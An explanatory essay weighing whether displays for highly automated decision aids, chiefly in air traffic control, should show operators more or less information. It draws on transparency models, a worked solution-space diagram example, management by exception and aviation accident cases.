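# Should displays for highly automated decision aids show operators more information or less?

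## Highly automated decision aids and what their displays can show

A decision aid is a system that recommends a solution to a human operator, or carries one out while the operator supervises. Air traffic control, uninhabited-vehicle operations and nuclear control rooms use or are testing them, and many people now use AI models in much the same way. As the machine takes over more of the work, designers must decide how much of that work to show on the operator's display. Some argue that a system that does more must also show more, or the operator cannot supervise it. Others reply that people automate a job to stop attending to it, so the display should require less attention. Still others think the amount of information matters less than what kind it is and when it appears.

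When two aircraft at the same altitude are on a collision course, a controller normally has to keep them at least five nautical miles apart. A decision aid might advise turning one of them 15 degrees to the right. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues gave conflicts of this kind to 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and varied what the screen showed along with the advice.

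The simplest display shows only the advisory, as a line on the radar picture marking the new heading. The controller can follow it or work out unaided whether the turn is safe. Westin (2017) points out in *Strategic Conformance* that even excellent advice can be awkward in this form, because a single optimised heading hides the reasoning behind it and may be hard to evaluate.

A fuller display also shows the limits on safe solutions. Westin and colleagues did this with a solution-space diagram, which marks the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close to another. The controller can see that the advised heading avoids these conflicts and how much room there is on either side of it. The diagram describes the traffic, so it would look the same if the aid had recommended a different turn.

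Reasons are different because they concern the aid itself. In the experiment's most detailed condition, a short text explained the chosen solution and gave the separation it would leave between aircraft at their closest point. One advisory in the Italian simulation gave 6.6 nautical miles. A controller who prefers to keep eight can immediately see that the aid allows a smaller separation.

The experiment did not display alternatives, but Westin describes an earlier aid that did, the Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA). Its designers built a library of strategies that controllers use, and the system picked around four solutions likely to suit most controllers. It showed these in a list, with one ranked best. For the converging pair, the list might contain the 15-degree turn, a turn for the other aircraft, a climb and a change of speed.

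These displays cannot be ranked neatly by how much information they show, because a controller could have the list without any reasons, or the limits without the list.

### How much the machine does

The usual vocabulary for how much a machine does comes from a report on remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated them in roughly this form:

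| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
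| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person |

From level 7 upwards, the computer always acts on its own, and almost all that changes is how much it reports. At these levels, the scale therefore ties more automation to less information. But a system that acts alone can still show everything it does, so any argument about displays has to consider how much a system automates separately from how much it shows.

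A single ladder also doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. For the two aircraft, the stages are tracking them on radar, predicting that they will come too close, choosing the 15-degree turn, and sending the instruction to the cockpit. A simple conflict alert automates the tracking and prediction and leaves the rest to the controller.

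Decision aids count as highly automated when the machine also does most of the deciding, whether a person or the machine carries out the decision. They include aids that offer one advisory and wait for approval, which air traffic researchers call management by consent, and aids that act unless the operator intervenes, which is called management by exception. CORA's list is a borderline case because the controller still chooses, but from a short list that favours one option. Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of the work, from gathering information to acting, the machine does instead of the person. The higher the degree of automation, the more it tends to matter how operators cope when the automation fails.

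Under this scheme, Westin classes the solution-space diagram as a high level of automation for integrating information, since the computer does the geometry, but the controller still chooses and acts. On its own, the diagram is therefore not a highly automated decision aid. Adding it to an advisory gives the controller more information and also automates some of the analysis needed to check the advice, so if controllers then decide better, the extra information may not be the only reason.

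### Two opposite meanings of "transparent"

The usual word for showing how an aid works is "transparency", but different fields use it in nearly opposite ways. In remote operation and computer networking, a technology is transparent if it is designed so well that the user stops noticing it and seems to deal with the task directly. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call automation transparent if the operator can observe its goals, inner workings and effects. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call these "seeing-through" and "seeing-into" transparency in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*. A request for a more transparent system could therefore mean that the display should show more information or less.

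Electronic stability control in cars is a good argument for seeing through the automation. It silently compensates for lost traction during braking and steering, and Skraaning and colleagues see little technical reason to show drivers how.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary case. Its larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing than on older 737s, which made it easier for pilots to pitch the nose up too steeply. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too high an angle. Boeing assumed MCAS was fail-safe and left it out of the flight crew manual and the transition training. On two flights, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and both aircraft crashed after the pilots struggled to counter a system they could not see or understand.

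Skraaning and colleagues expect a radical seeing-into approach to overload operators, so they do not conclude that designers should expose everything. They also speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had compared several sensors. The two examples differ in whether anyone has to step in. A driver has no decision to make about stability control, whereas the pilots did have one to make about MCAS, although Boeing had designed it as if they never would. An operator who must approve each advisory has a decision to make every time, so that kind of aid cannot really be fully invisible. Whether an aid could be invisible under management by exception is more debatable.

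In work on decision aids, transparency normally means how far a display lets the operator see what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Regulators already ask for some of this. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors design standard, says that a system should keep users informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. Advocates of showing more information could cite that provision. Advocates of showing less could cite the same chapter's call for the simplest interface consistent with the user's tasks, and its rule against automation that takes significant attention away from the primary task.

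### What the automation is doing, why, and what it expects

The best-known account of what a seeing-into display should contain comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. They then set out what an automated agent has to display to support an operator's awareness of the agent itself. Their model has three levels:

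- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the action it proposes. In the aircraft case, these two are in conflict and the advice is to turn one of them 15 degrees right.
- Level 2 covers why: the reasoning, and the constraints that went into the plan. The turn might take the slower aircraft behind the faster one.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects: the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty. The pair should pass 6.6 miles apart, give or take the effect of the wind.

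A display can show a higher level without showing every level below it. Chen and colleagues say that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, without the reasoning. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) also treats the levels as independent.

Even so, experiments often add each level on top of the previous ones. One study in the 2018 paper used a display for a robotic mule, a small ground robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants saw four versions: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it. That design can show whether adding a layer helps, but not how people would do with predictions but no reasons, the combination Chen and colleagues suggest for hurried operators.

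Skraaning and colleagues object more broadly that displays built on the model differ in which information they assign to each level, even when they come from the laboratory that developed it. They also consider the experimental results too uneven to validate the model. The aircraft case shows how easily information can be sorted wrongly. The 6.6-mile separation is both a reason for the turn, because the aid works to that margin, and a prediction of the turn's result. A list of alternatives has no obvious level. Chen and colleagues separately mention comparing solutions, which they call "broadening". The three levels are still useful labels for what a display contains, as long as readers don't take level 3 to mean "more transparent than level 2".

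### What studies measure, and why acceptance is not correct use

Researchers judge displays by different outcomes. A review by Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, covered transparency's effects on operator performance, response time, situation awareness, perceived usability and workload. Workload is the mental effort a task demands, and operators usually rate it themselves. To measure situation awareness, experimenters often interrupt the simulation and ask operators what is happening and what will happen next. Response time is the time between an advisory appearing and the operator answering it.

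Many studies also report acceptance, the share of advisories that the operator follows, whether or not they are right. In the study by Westin and colleagues, controllers could take an advisory as given, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish group could reject the advisory outright. The acceptance rate therefore depends on whether researchers count a five-degree adjustment as acceptance. The controllers also rated how far they agreed with each advisory, and responded to the statement "I can understand why the system suggested that solution." Westin and colleagues stress that better understanding does not necessarily lead to more acceptance, because a controller who understands an advisory better may have a better reason to turn it down.

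Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display that reveals an unreliable system should lower trust. The FAA chapter warns that higher trust is not always better, since a trusting user may overlook the automation's errors.

Employers and passengers presumably care whether operators use an aid correctly, following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues classify operators' responses using terms from signal detection theory. Following right advice is a hit, and overriding it is a miss. Following wrong advice is a false alarm, and overriding it is a correct rejection. An experiment can measure all four only if some of the advice is wrong. In Westin's thesis, every advisory was deliberately safe and correct so that distrust would not confound the results. That suits a study of what controllers will accept, but it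 gives them no chance to catch an error.

An invented example shows how much acceptance of an aid can differ from correct use of it. The aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the same operator uses it with a bare display, an informative one, and one that is only persuasive.

| Display | Right advisories followed (of 80) | Wrong advisories followed (of 20) | Acceptance | Wrong advisories rejected | Correct decisions |
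|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 72 | 12 | 84 | 8 | 80 |
| Informative | 74 | 8 | 82 | 12 | 86 |
| Persuasive | 78 | 18 | 96 | 2 | 80 |

The informative display yields six more correct decisions than either of the other displays, but it ranks last on acceptance. The persuasive display raises acceptance from 84 to 96 but leaves the number of correct decisions at 80, which an operator would also get by following every advisory without checking it.

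Displays with equal scores can also lead to different mistakes. With the bare display, the operator rejects eight good advisories and follows 12 bad ones. With the persuasive display, the operator rejects two good ones and follows 18 bad ones. The persuasive display is probably worse, because rejecting a good turn may add a few minutes of flying time, while following a bad one can put two aircraft too close together.

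The example counts every rejected wrong advisory as a correct decision. Chen and colleagues also include the possibility that the operator overrides wrong advice but then makes the wrong correction. The table would therefore overstate the performance of a display that exposed bad advice without helping the operator find a safe turn.

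## The case for showing more as automation does more

An operator who spots a bad advisory still has to find a safe alternative, often in a hurry. Since the early 1980s, human factors researchers have argued that automation tends to leave people with this kind of work, and that machines which do more should therefore also show more. Their texts add up to an argument with four steps:

1. However much the machine does, the operator still has to approve its decisions, notice when it fails and take over.
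2. Those duties depend on information that the machine now processes out of sight.
3. A capable machine may solve problems in ways the operator would not, so the operator can't reliably guess what it is doing.
4. Communication between machine and operator must therefore grow as automation does.

### The work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving operators the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

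Taking over from automation is difficult. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were forming predictions and plans, which takes longer than reading the current values off the dials. Someone who has only been monitoring may have no predictions or plans ready when the alarm sounds. That person is probably also out of practice when the plant is behaving strangely and needs an unusually skilled operator.

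A better display could give operators some of the information they lack, but they would still need practice controlling the system themselves. Bainbridge recommends some hands-on control in every shift, or time in a simulator.

Monitoring is a bigger problem for the argument. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concludes that automatic alarms have to catch rare faults. Designers could display the correct target values, but operators will not watch them if the automation hardly ever fails. And if the computer can generate the targets, it can also do the checking. So showing more information does little to help operators detect failures unless something draws their attention to it.

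Some failures also happen too fast for any display to help. When a process can fail within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, Bainbridge calls for a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process. The argument for richer displays is strongest where the operator must approve each decision, or where problems develop over minutes. Air traffic conflicts often meet both conditions.

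### Automation that compensates silently

In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it, badly damaged. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, uses the case to argue that inadequate feedback is the real fault in such accidents, which people wrongly blame on too much automation.

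Norman imagines a captain who hands control either to an autopilot or to the first officer. For the captain, the flying is "automated" in both cases. But a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably mention it, and the crew would start looking for the cause.

Something similar happened on another flight that was leaking fuel from one wing. The autopilot quietly corrected for the imbalance. The second officer noticed that the wrong tank was emptying, though he didn't know why, and told the captain. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

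Norman also describes a case without automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer did not realise, because this captain rarely answered callouts. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. Norman takes this as evidence that silence is dangerous whether it comes from a machine or a person.

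These cases show how a silent autopilot can lead to an accident, but not how often more feedback would prevent one. They also don't show that the crews lacked data. In the fuel leak, the autopilot was turning the control wheel in front of three people. Norman later took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator. The second officer had read the report of the original incident but again failed to notice the wheel moving, so an extra dial might have gone unnoticed too.

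In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) distinguish data availability, the mere presence of data, from observability, which is how easily people can get meaning from the data. A display with good observability helps people notice things they were not looking for. Woods and Sarter found that pilots rarely discovered a misunderstanding with the automation from its displays. More often, they discovered it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend.

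According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediate instruction, it gives weak feedback, and they have gaps in their understanding of it. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX met all three conditions.

An informative display can also mislead. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which lost its satellite positioning signal and began estimating its position from speed and heading. The electronic chart still showed the ship on course and gave no clear sign that the data behind it had deteriorated. The crew trusted the chart for more than 24 hours, despite lights on the shore and changes in the colour of the water, until the ship ran aground.

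The claim that automation hides what operators need is well founded, but the missing information differs from case to case. The 747 crew needed to know how hard the autopilot was working, and the ship's crew needed to know where its position estimate came from. A designer could easily add information to a display and still leave out both.

### When the machine solves the problem differently

A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster. Bainbridge therefore thinks an operator cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the operator has no obvious basis for judging its decisions and has been given what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

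Westin, Borst and Hilburn apply a similar argument to air traffic control. Advanced automation distances controllers from the task and may also solve conflicts in ways they would not choose. When it does something unexpected, controllers can't use their own way of solving the problem to explain it. Westin and his colleagues conclude that more automation makes the human, and communication between human and machine, "more important, not less". Lee and Seppelt likewise say that the human role becomes more important as automation becomes more powerful.

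Besides improving communication, designers can deal with this mismatch by changing the automation itself. Bainbridge says that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Lee and Seppelt add that a simpler, less capable system may produce better results when a person works with it. Westin's research is partly about conformance, or how closely an advisory matches the way the individual controller would have solved the conflict. He expected conformance to matter less when the display made the advice easier to understand.

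If conformance and transparency can partly replace each other, a more capable machine needs a richer display when designers choose to keep its unfamiliar methods, not simply because it is more capable. Designers will often want to keep those methods, since they may be the reason for using the machine.

The task Bainbridge called impossible is more feasible for some decisions than for others. Checking that a solution is safe can be much easier than finding the best one. A controller can't repeat an optimisation over dozens of flights, but can check whether one heading keeps two aircraft five miles apart. A display can help a lot with that check, even if the controller still has to take the optimisation on trust.

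### More at every moment, or more when needed?

Woods and Sarter draw the general conclusion that as machines gain autonomy, authority and complexity, their observability has to increase. They do not want everything visible all the time, and they think an audible signal whenever the automation adjusted an aircraft's trim would probably be too much. A single alarm at a fixed threshold often comes too early or too late, so they prefer feedback that escalates in stages as the automation has more trouble or nears the limit of its authority. Norman also wants continual feedback, but it should be "informative, yet nonintrusive", and he admits that in 1989 nobody knew how to provide it.

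Another option is to keep the display simple and let operators request more detail. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes this for an air traffic agent called Mallard. Controllers would normally see planned trajectories, clearances ready for review, and conflict alerts with suggested resolutions. They could open more detailed tools to see why the agent chose a strategy. The developers have built prototypes but have not yet tested how well the two displays work with controllers.

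People need more information when things go wrong, which is also when they have the least time to request it. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle, in which trouble increases the demands for monitoring, attention and communication at once. Bainbridge warns that requesting a different display adds work for operators when a changing process sets the pace of their decisions. She wants at least one permanent source for each type of information that operators can't easily derive from another, and she doesn't want them to have to switch displays within a single decision. She also warns that a display ideal for normal operation can hide the start of an abnormal condition.

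These texts support making much more information available but keeping only some of it constantly visible. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that displays should show more whenever automation does more, but it is much easier to defend. The display should always show what the automation is doing and how close it is to its limits. Some of the other information should appear automatically when conditions change.

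Seeing the problem also helps little if the operator can't act on it. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) pairs observability with directability, the ability to redirect the machine smoothly. A controller who dislikes a 15-degree turn should be able to change it without switching off the aid and starting again.

Woods has since extended the argument to AI agents in a set of slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025). The slides present a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. Crews had trouble with hidden changes in how the automation was configured, which supports showing more. But they also had trouble with alert overload, which could hide the cues they needed. Although Woods is a leading advocate of observability, he does not assume that every added explanation will help. His slides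 also mention a study in which AI explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and machine.

### Ecological displays

Designers can add information without overloading the eyes by using another sense. Lee and Seppelt report that pilots noticed 83% of cockpit mode changes with visual alerts and 100% with vibrations on the wrist, which did not interfere with visual tasks. But a vibration can't show why one turn is safe and another is not, so designers need a picture that makes such complicated relationships easy to see.

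Ecological interface design is a method for producing such pictures. "Ecological" refers to the operator's work environment. To help decide what to show, designers first analyse that environment at several levels, from the system's purposes down to its physical parts. For air traffic control, the levels might run from safe and efficient traffic, through the separation rule and the physics of relative motion, to individual aircraft.

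Designers decide how to show information by considering how operators will use the display. Operators may react to what they see, follow a familiar rule, or reason through a new problem. A good ecological display supports all three.

For example, the boiling point of water depends on pressure, so an operator with separate temperature and pressure gauges has to combine the readings mentally. A graphic could show how far the water is from boiling at the current pressure. It would add little new data, but it would show the relationship the operator cares about. That relationship holds whatever caused the temperature to rise, so the display may help even with a fault its designers did not foresee.

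Air traffic controllers normally have to project the paths of aircraft in their heads to estimate whether any two will come too close. The solution-space diagram does this geometry for them.

### Deriving the solution-space diagram

Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, each flying straight at 450 knots. The controller has selected aircraft A, which is flying north. Aircraft B is 40 nautical miles north-east of A and flying west. If neither changes course, they will collide in just under four minutes.

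The diagram for A follows from five steps:

1. **Draw the protected zone.** Put a circle around B with a radius *R* of 5 nautical miles, the required separation. A must stay outside it.
2. **Treat B as stationary.** Subtract B's velocity from A's to get the relative velocity, *V*<sub>rel</sub> = *V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>. This is how A appears to move when seen from B. Here, A appears to fly north-east at about 636 knots, straight towards B.
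3. **Find the dangerous directions.** Draw the two lines from A that just touch the circle. Any relative velocity pointing between them leads into the protected zone, and its speed affects only how soon. Each line meets the circle's radius at a right angle. This forms a right-angled triangle whose longest side is *d*, the distance between the aircraft, and whose side opposite the angle at A is *R*. The half-angle of the cone is therefore θ = arcsin(*R*/*d*). With *R* = 5 and *d* = 40, it is arcsin(0.125), or about 7.2 degrees.
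4. **Shift the cone by B's velocity.** Controllers can't assign a relative velocity, only a heading and speed for A. Since *V*<sub>A</sub> = *V*<sub>rel</sub> + *V*<sub>B</sub>, adding B's velocity to every point in the cone gives every velocity for A that would cause a conflict. The cone keeps its shape and direction, but its tip moves to B's velocity, 450 knots west.
5. **Keep only what A can fly.** On the diagram, direction from the centre represents A's heading and distance from the centre represents its speed. Two circles mark A's minimum and maximum speeds. The part of the cone between them is the no-go zone.

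A's current velocity lies in the middle of that zone. Since both aircraft fly at the same speed, turning A changes the direction of the relative velocity by half the angle of the turn. A must therefore turn by more than 14.4 degrees, twice the half-angle of the cone. The 15-degree right turn from the earlier example is just enough and takes A behind B.

The closest approach is *d* multiplied by the sine of the angle between the relative velocity and the line from A to B. For a few possible instructions, this gives:

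| Instruction to A | Angle from the line to B | Closest approach (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0° | 0 |
| Slow to 420 knots | 2.0° | 1.4 |
| Turn 10° right | 5.0° | 3.5 |
| Turn 15° right | 7.5° | 5.2 |
| Turn 24° right | 12.0° | 8.3 |

A controller who saw only the 15-degree advisory would not know that a 10-degree turn is unsafe, or that 15 degrees leaves a margin of just 0.2 miles. The diagram shows the advised heading barely outside the no-go zone. A controller who likes to keep eight miles between aircraft would want to turn A much further.

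The diagram also shows why changing speed is unlikely to work. On its current heading, A would have to slow to below about 350 knots or speed up to above about 580. Westin notes that en-route aircraft have a narrow range of usable speeds, so the no-go zone would probably cover every speed A could fly on that heading.

Delay makes the problem harder. After one minute, the aircraft are 29.4 miles apart and the cone's half-angle has grown to 9.8 degrees. The same 15-degree turn would then leave only 3.8 miles between them, so A would need to turn nearly 20 degrees instead. The calculation assumes that aircraft turn instantly and hold their speeds exactly, so a real controller would want extra room.

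With practice, a controller can read B's speed and heading from the triangle's tip, and B's position from the triangle's shape, which opens towards B and widens as B gets closer. In Westin's version, red marks conflicts that would happen sooner and orange marks later ones. A simplified version shows only the unsafe headings at A's current speed, as a band around the aircraft. In the example, it would mark an arc of about 29 degrees. That is enough to check the advised turn, but the controller would have to scroll through other speeds in 10-knot steps to reconstruct the triangle.

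### How far the diagram meets the need

The diagram makes an advisory easier to approve or reject, and it helps a controller who rejects one take over and find another turn. It also replaces several separate estimates with one shape. But every nearby aircraft adds another shape, and Westin reports that users of the simplified version had trouble with small, overlapping zones. Even a well-chosen diagram takes effort to read, and controllers' results with this one have been mixed.

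The diagram can't show why an aid preferred one safe turn over another. Aids that plan within the same space as the diagram might reduce this problem. *Solution space path planning* (2026) develops a real-time planning algorithm of this kind for en-route traffic. If the planner and the controller work from the same limits, the controller may find the planner's choices easier to follow, which is close to what Bainbridge wanted.

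But if the aid and the diagram share the same wrong position for B, the diagram will make a dangerous turn look safe. The Royal Majesty's chart failed in much this way. An ecological display therefore also needs to show how good its data are, and perhaps give operators access to the raw readings.

Bainbridge raises a problem that would develop more slowly. People remember information better when they have to work out what it means, so operators may learn less about a process from a display that makes everything obvious. A controller who has always had the triangles could struggle to find a safe turn if they disappeared. Bainbridge offers this as speculation, but if she is right, a display could make each decision easier while leaving operators less able to manage without it.

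## The case for showing less as automation does more

Even a compact display such as the solution-space diagram takes time to read. If a controller needs 20 seconds to find a safe heading unaided, an aid that finds one instantly saves only five seconds if the controller then spends 15 studying the reasons for it. Organisations buy automation largely so that people can attend to something else, and a display that makes the operator follow every step uses up most of the time saved.

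People can favor showing operators less without wanting to keep them ignorant. They may see automation as delegation. A manager who gives a deputy a budget sets limits and expects to hear about anything outside them, but doesn't ask to see each invoice. On this view, information is worth showing if it could change what the operator does. As the machine takes over more decisions, the operator has fewer left to make, so the display should show less.

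The upper levels of the ten-level scale already allow the computer to tell the operator less. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Research Council, 1998) says that at level 9 the computer informs the operator "only if it, the computer, decides to". In practice, a designer has decided in advance which actions the computer will report.

A similar scale for military aircraft, in McDaniel's *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, goes further. It describes total automation as "transparent to the operator", meaning that it is invisible to the pilot, who neither monitors the function nor responds to it. But the scale only lists what designers could build, and McDaniel thinks the higher levels suit functions that are highly reliable and not very critical.

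### Management by exception

The idea of reporting only exceptions is older than computers. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace it to writers on factory management in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In 1911 Frederick Taylor recommended that managers receive condensed reports in which an assistant had marked the especially good and especially bad results. Computers later took over the assistant's job. In 1988 Wiener stated an "exception principle" for automated systems, which was that they should leave managers alone while things are going to plan.

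Air traffic planners had a practical reason to favor showing less. If a controller has to direct every aircraft, the controller's attention limits how many aircraft the airspace can hold. Under the "free flight" proposals of the 1990s, pilots would choose their own routes and take more responsibility for staying apart, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. If displays had still required controllers to follow every flight, their attention would have remained the limit.

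The main objection is that a person kept out of the work cannot judge an exception. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, which is odd behaviour in the process, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the anomaly isn't coping. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but if their pilots are already turning away, the controller has no reason to intervene. Software can detect the convergence fairly easily, but detecting that the pilots are about to mishandle it is much harder.

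Dekker and Woods wanted to see what the job would demand, so they showed four controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher a radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had just lost its radio and possibly its altitude reporting, shortly after its crew reported starting to climb. The group had to handle the situation under free-flight rules.

The controllers discussed several options and agreed on none. One wanted to take control of all the incoming traffic, which another thought would be "a mad scramble". Controlling only the nearest aircraft would leave those behind them free to do something unexpected. A general warning wouldn't help much, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

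Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who intervenes early must restrict many aircraft without much evidence that it is necessary, but one who waits for the evidence may have no time left to use it. Adding an alarm only moves the choice to whoever sets its threshold. Experience may not help much either, because if an early intervention works, nothing happens, and the controller never finds out whether it was needed.

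The exercise was small and used still pictures with no time limit. Some of the missing information couldn't have appeared on any display because the equipment that would have sent it had failed. So the study is better evidence that distance from the work makes exceptions hard to judge than that a richer display would fix this. Dekker and Woods do think displays could help, and like Woods and Sarter, they want feedback that builds up as the machine has more trouble.

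Taylor's own version included more information than later versions do. His summaries were supposed to cover every element of the business and give the manager a full view in a few minutes. A controller who regularly got an overview of the whole sector, with the exceptions marked, would be in a better position than one who heard nothing until an alarm.

### Cockpits that stay dark

Airliners have the best-known quiet displays. FlightGlobal's *Airbus cockpit/control milestones* dates the "dark, quiet cockpit" to 1982, when the Indonesian airline Garuda received an A300 built for two pilots. The light on a selector switch came on only when its system was off or had failed, so the pilots had no lights to distract them when nothing had failed.

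The principle is now standard at Airbus. According to Airbus's *A330neo cockpit* (2021), lights on the overhead panel show only where the crew needs to act, and if all of them are out, the aircraft is ready to fly. Pilots therefore don't have to check a light for each system that is working normally.

But only part of the cockpit is dark. The same article describes what Airbus has added to the flight displays: a symbol for the aircraft's actual path, marks for its energy, and the identity and direction of surrounding traffic. Pilots see less about systems that require no action and more about where the aircraft is going. This fits the narrower argument that a display should leave out what the operator has no decision to make about better than it fits a general policy of showing less.

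A dark panel is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that everything is fine or that the warning system has failed. The FAA chapter therefore recommends that automation which runs for long periods without incident give some indication that it is still monitoring. One small signal would be enough, so the cockpit could stay nearly as quiet.

A bigger difficulty is that the person who sees a light has to understand what it means. In 2007, pilots of an American Airlines MD-82 climbing out of St. Louis saw a light for an engine starter valve that was stuck open. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, report that the pilots weren't sure how to interpret it and did not open the relevant checklist. Moments later the engine fire alert sounded, apparently surprising the first officer, who had not expected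 a stuck valve to cause a fire. The MD-82 was an older design, but a dark cockpit depends even more on pilots understanding the few lights that come on.

Operators can also give a light too much attention. McDaniel recalls the L-1011 airliner that descended on autopilot into a Florida swamp while its crew dealt with a faulty warning bulb.

### Suppressing alarms

In a control room, a single fault can set off dozens of alarms. If a pump stops, low flow, low pressure and high temperature may each trigger an alarm. Alarm suppression hides the alarms that follow from a known cause and those that are irrelevant in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump the operators have switched off.

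The accident that best supports suppression is the 2010 engine failure on a Qantas A380. The engine burst after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged systems throughout the aircraft. Mosier and colleagues describe a crew who worked through alerts for more than 90 minutes. The system often directed them to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance. The crew eventually set the alerts aside and worked out what was still functioning, which allowed them to plan the landing.

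The crew would surely have benefited from fewer alerts, but what helped them was a different kind of information, an inventory of working systems. Mosier and colleagues also point out that the alerting logic could not take context into account. Software with that limitation might have suppressed the wrong alerts.

Any rule for suppressing alarms relies on the designer knowing why an alarm has gone off. For example, a rule that hides the low-flow alarm when a pump is off may also hide a leak in its pipe. Two other measures reduce the burden on the operator without removing evidence. The National Research Council describes a milder form of filtering that greys out less relevant items. The FAA chapter, drawing on guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends that warning systems identify the first alarm in a series, because it can point to the cause.

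### Clutter and short deadlines

A stream of routine messages confirming that all is well takes time to read and could also make the operator more likely to miss the message that matters. The FAA chapter warns that too much information at once makes visual search difficult. It also cites research showing that people get worse at detecting a signal as neutral background events become more frequent.

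A controller dealing with an emergency in Dekker and Woods's exercise made the same complaint about a proposal that every pilot announce each manoeuvre, saying, "I couldn't care less!"

The FAA chapter recommends that a decision aid present no more information than is essential to the immediate task. Explanations should start short, with more detail on request. The chapter also notes that users need less information about an aid's rules as a situation becomes familiar, which is a reason to show experienced operators less at any level of automation.

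Removing information from view can also create work. McDaniel compares the cockpit of the F-4 fighter, which was crowded with single-purpose knobs and dials, with newer cockpits that look much tidier. Even the position of a switch handle in the F-4 showed the state of its system, whereas a pilot in a newer cockpit may have to step through several menus to find the same information, with less time to do it because the aircraft is faster.

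Filtering creates another problem when the aid selects the evidence that operators use to check it. The FAA chapter recommends making automated and non-automated cues equally prominent, so that users can look for evidence against the automation's answer. A display that shows only the advisory and the information the aid selects makes that evidence harder to find.

Very short deadlines may be a better reason to remove the human decision than to shorten the display, though people often cite them for the latter. The FAA chapter advises against decision aids when there isn't enough time to act on a decision. If an operator has two seconds to approve an advisory but needs ten to judge it, a shorter message only makes the approval look more meaningful than it is.

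### One person, many machines

The argument from limited attention is strongest when one person supervises many machines. In a hypothetical case, an operator oversees 12 drones, each of which proposes a route change every two minutes. If reading the reasons for one change takes 15 seconds, reading the reasons for all 12 takes three minutes, so the operator can't keep up however good the explanations are.

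Now suppose the drones act alone and refer only one change in 20 to the operator, who then gets an average of 0.6 exceptions every two minutes. How well this works depends on how long each exception takes to resolve. The waiting times below come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that exceptions arrive at random and all take the same time to resolve.

| What the operator does | Work in every 120 seconds | Share of time | Average wait before the operator starts |
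|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the reasons for every change | 180 seconds | 150% | Grows without limit |
| Handles exceptions in 1 minute each | 36 seconds | 30% | 13 seconds |
| Handles exceptions in 3 minutes each | 108 seconds | 90% | 13.5 minutes |

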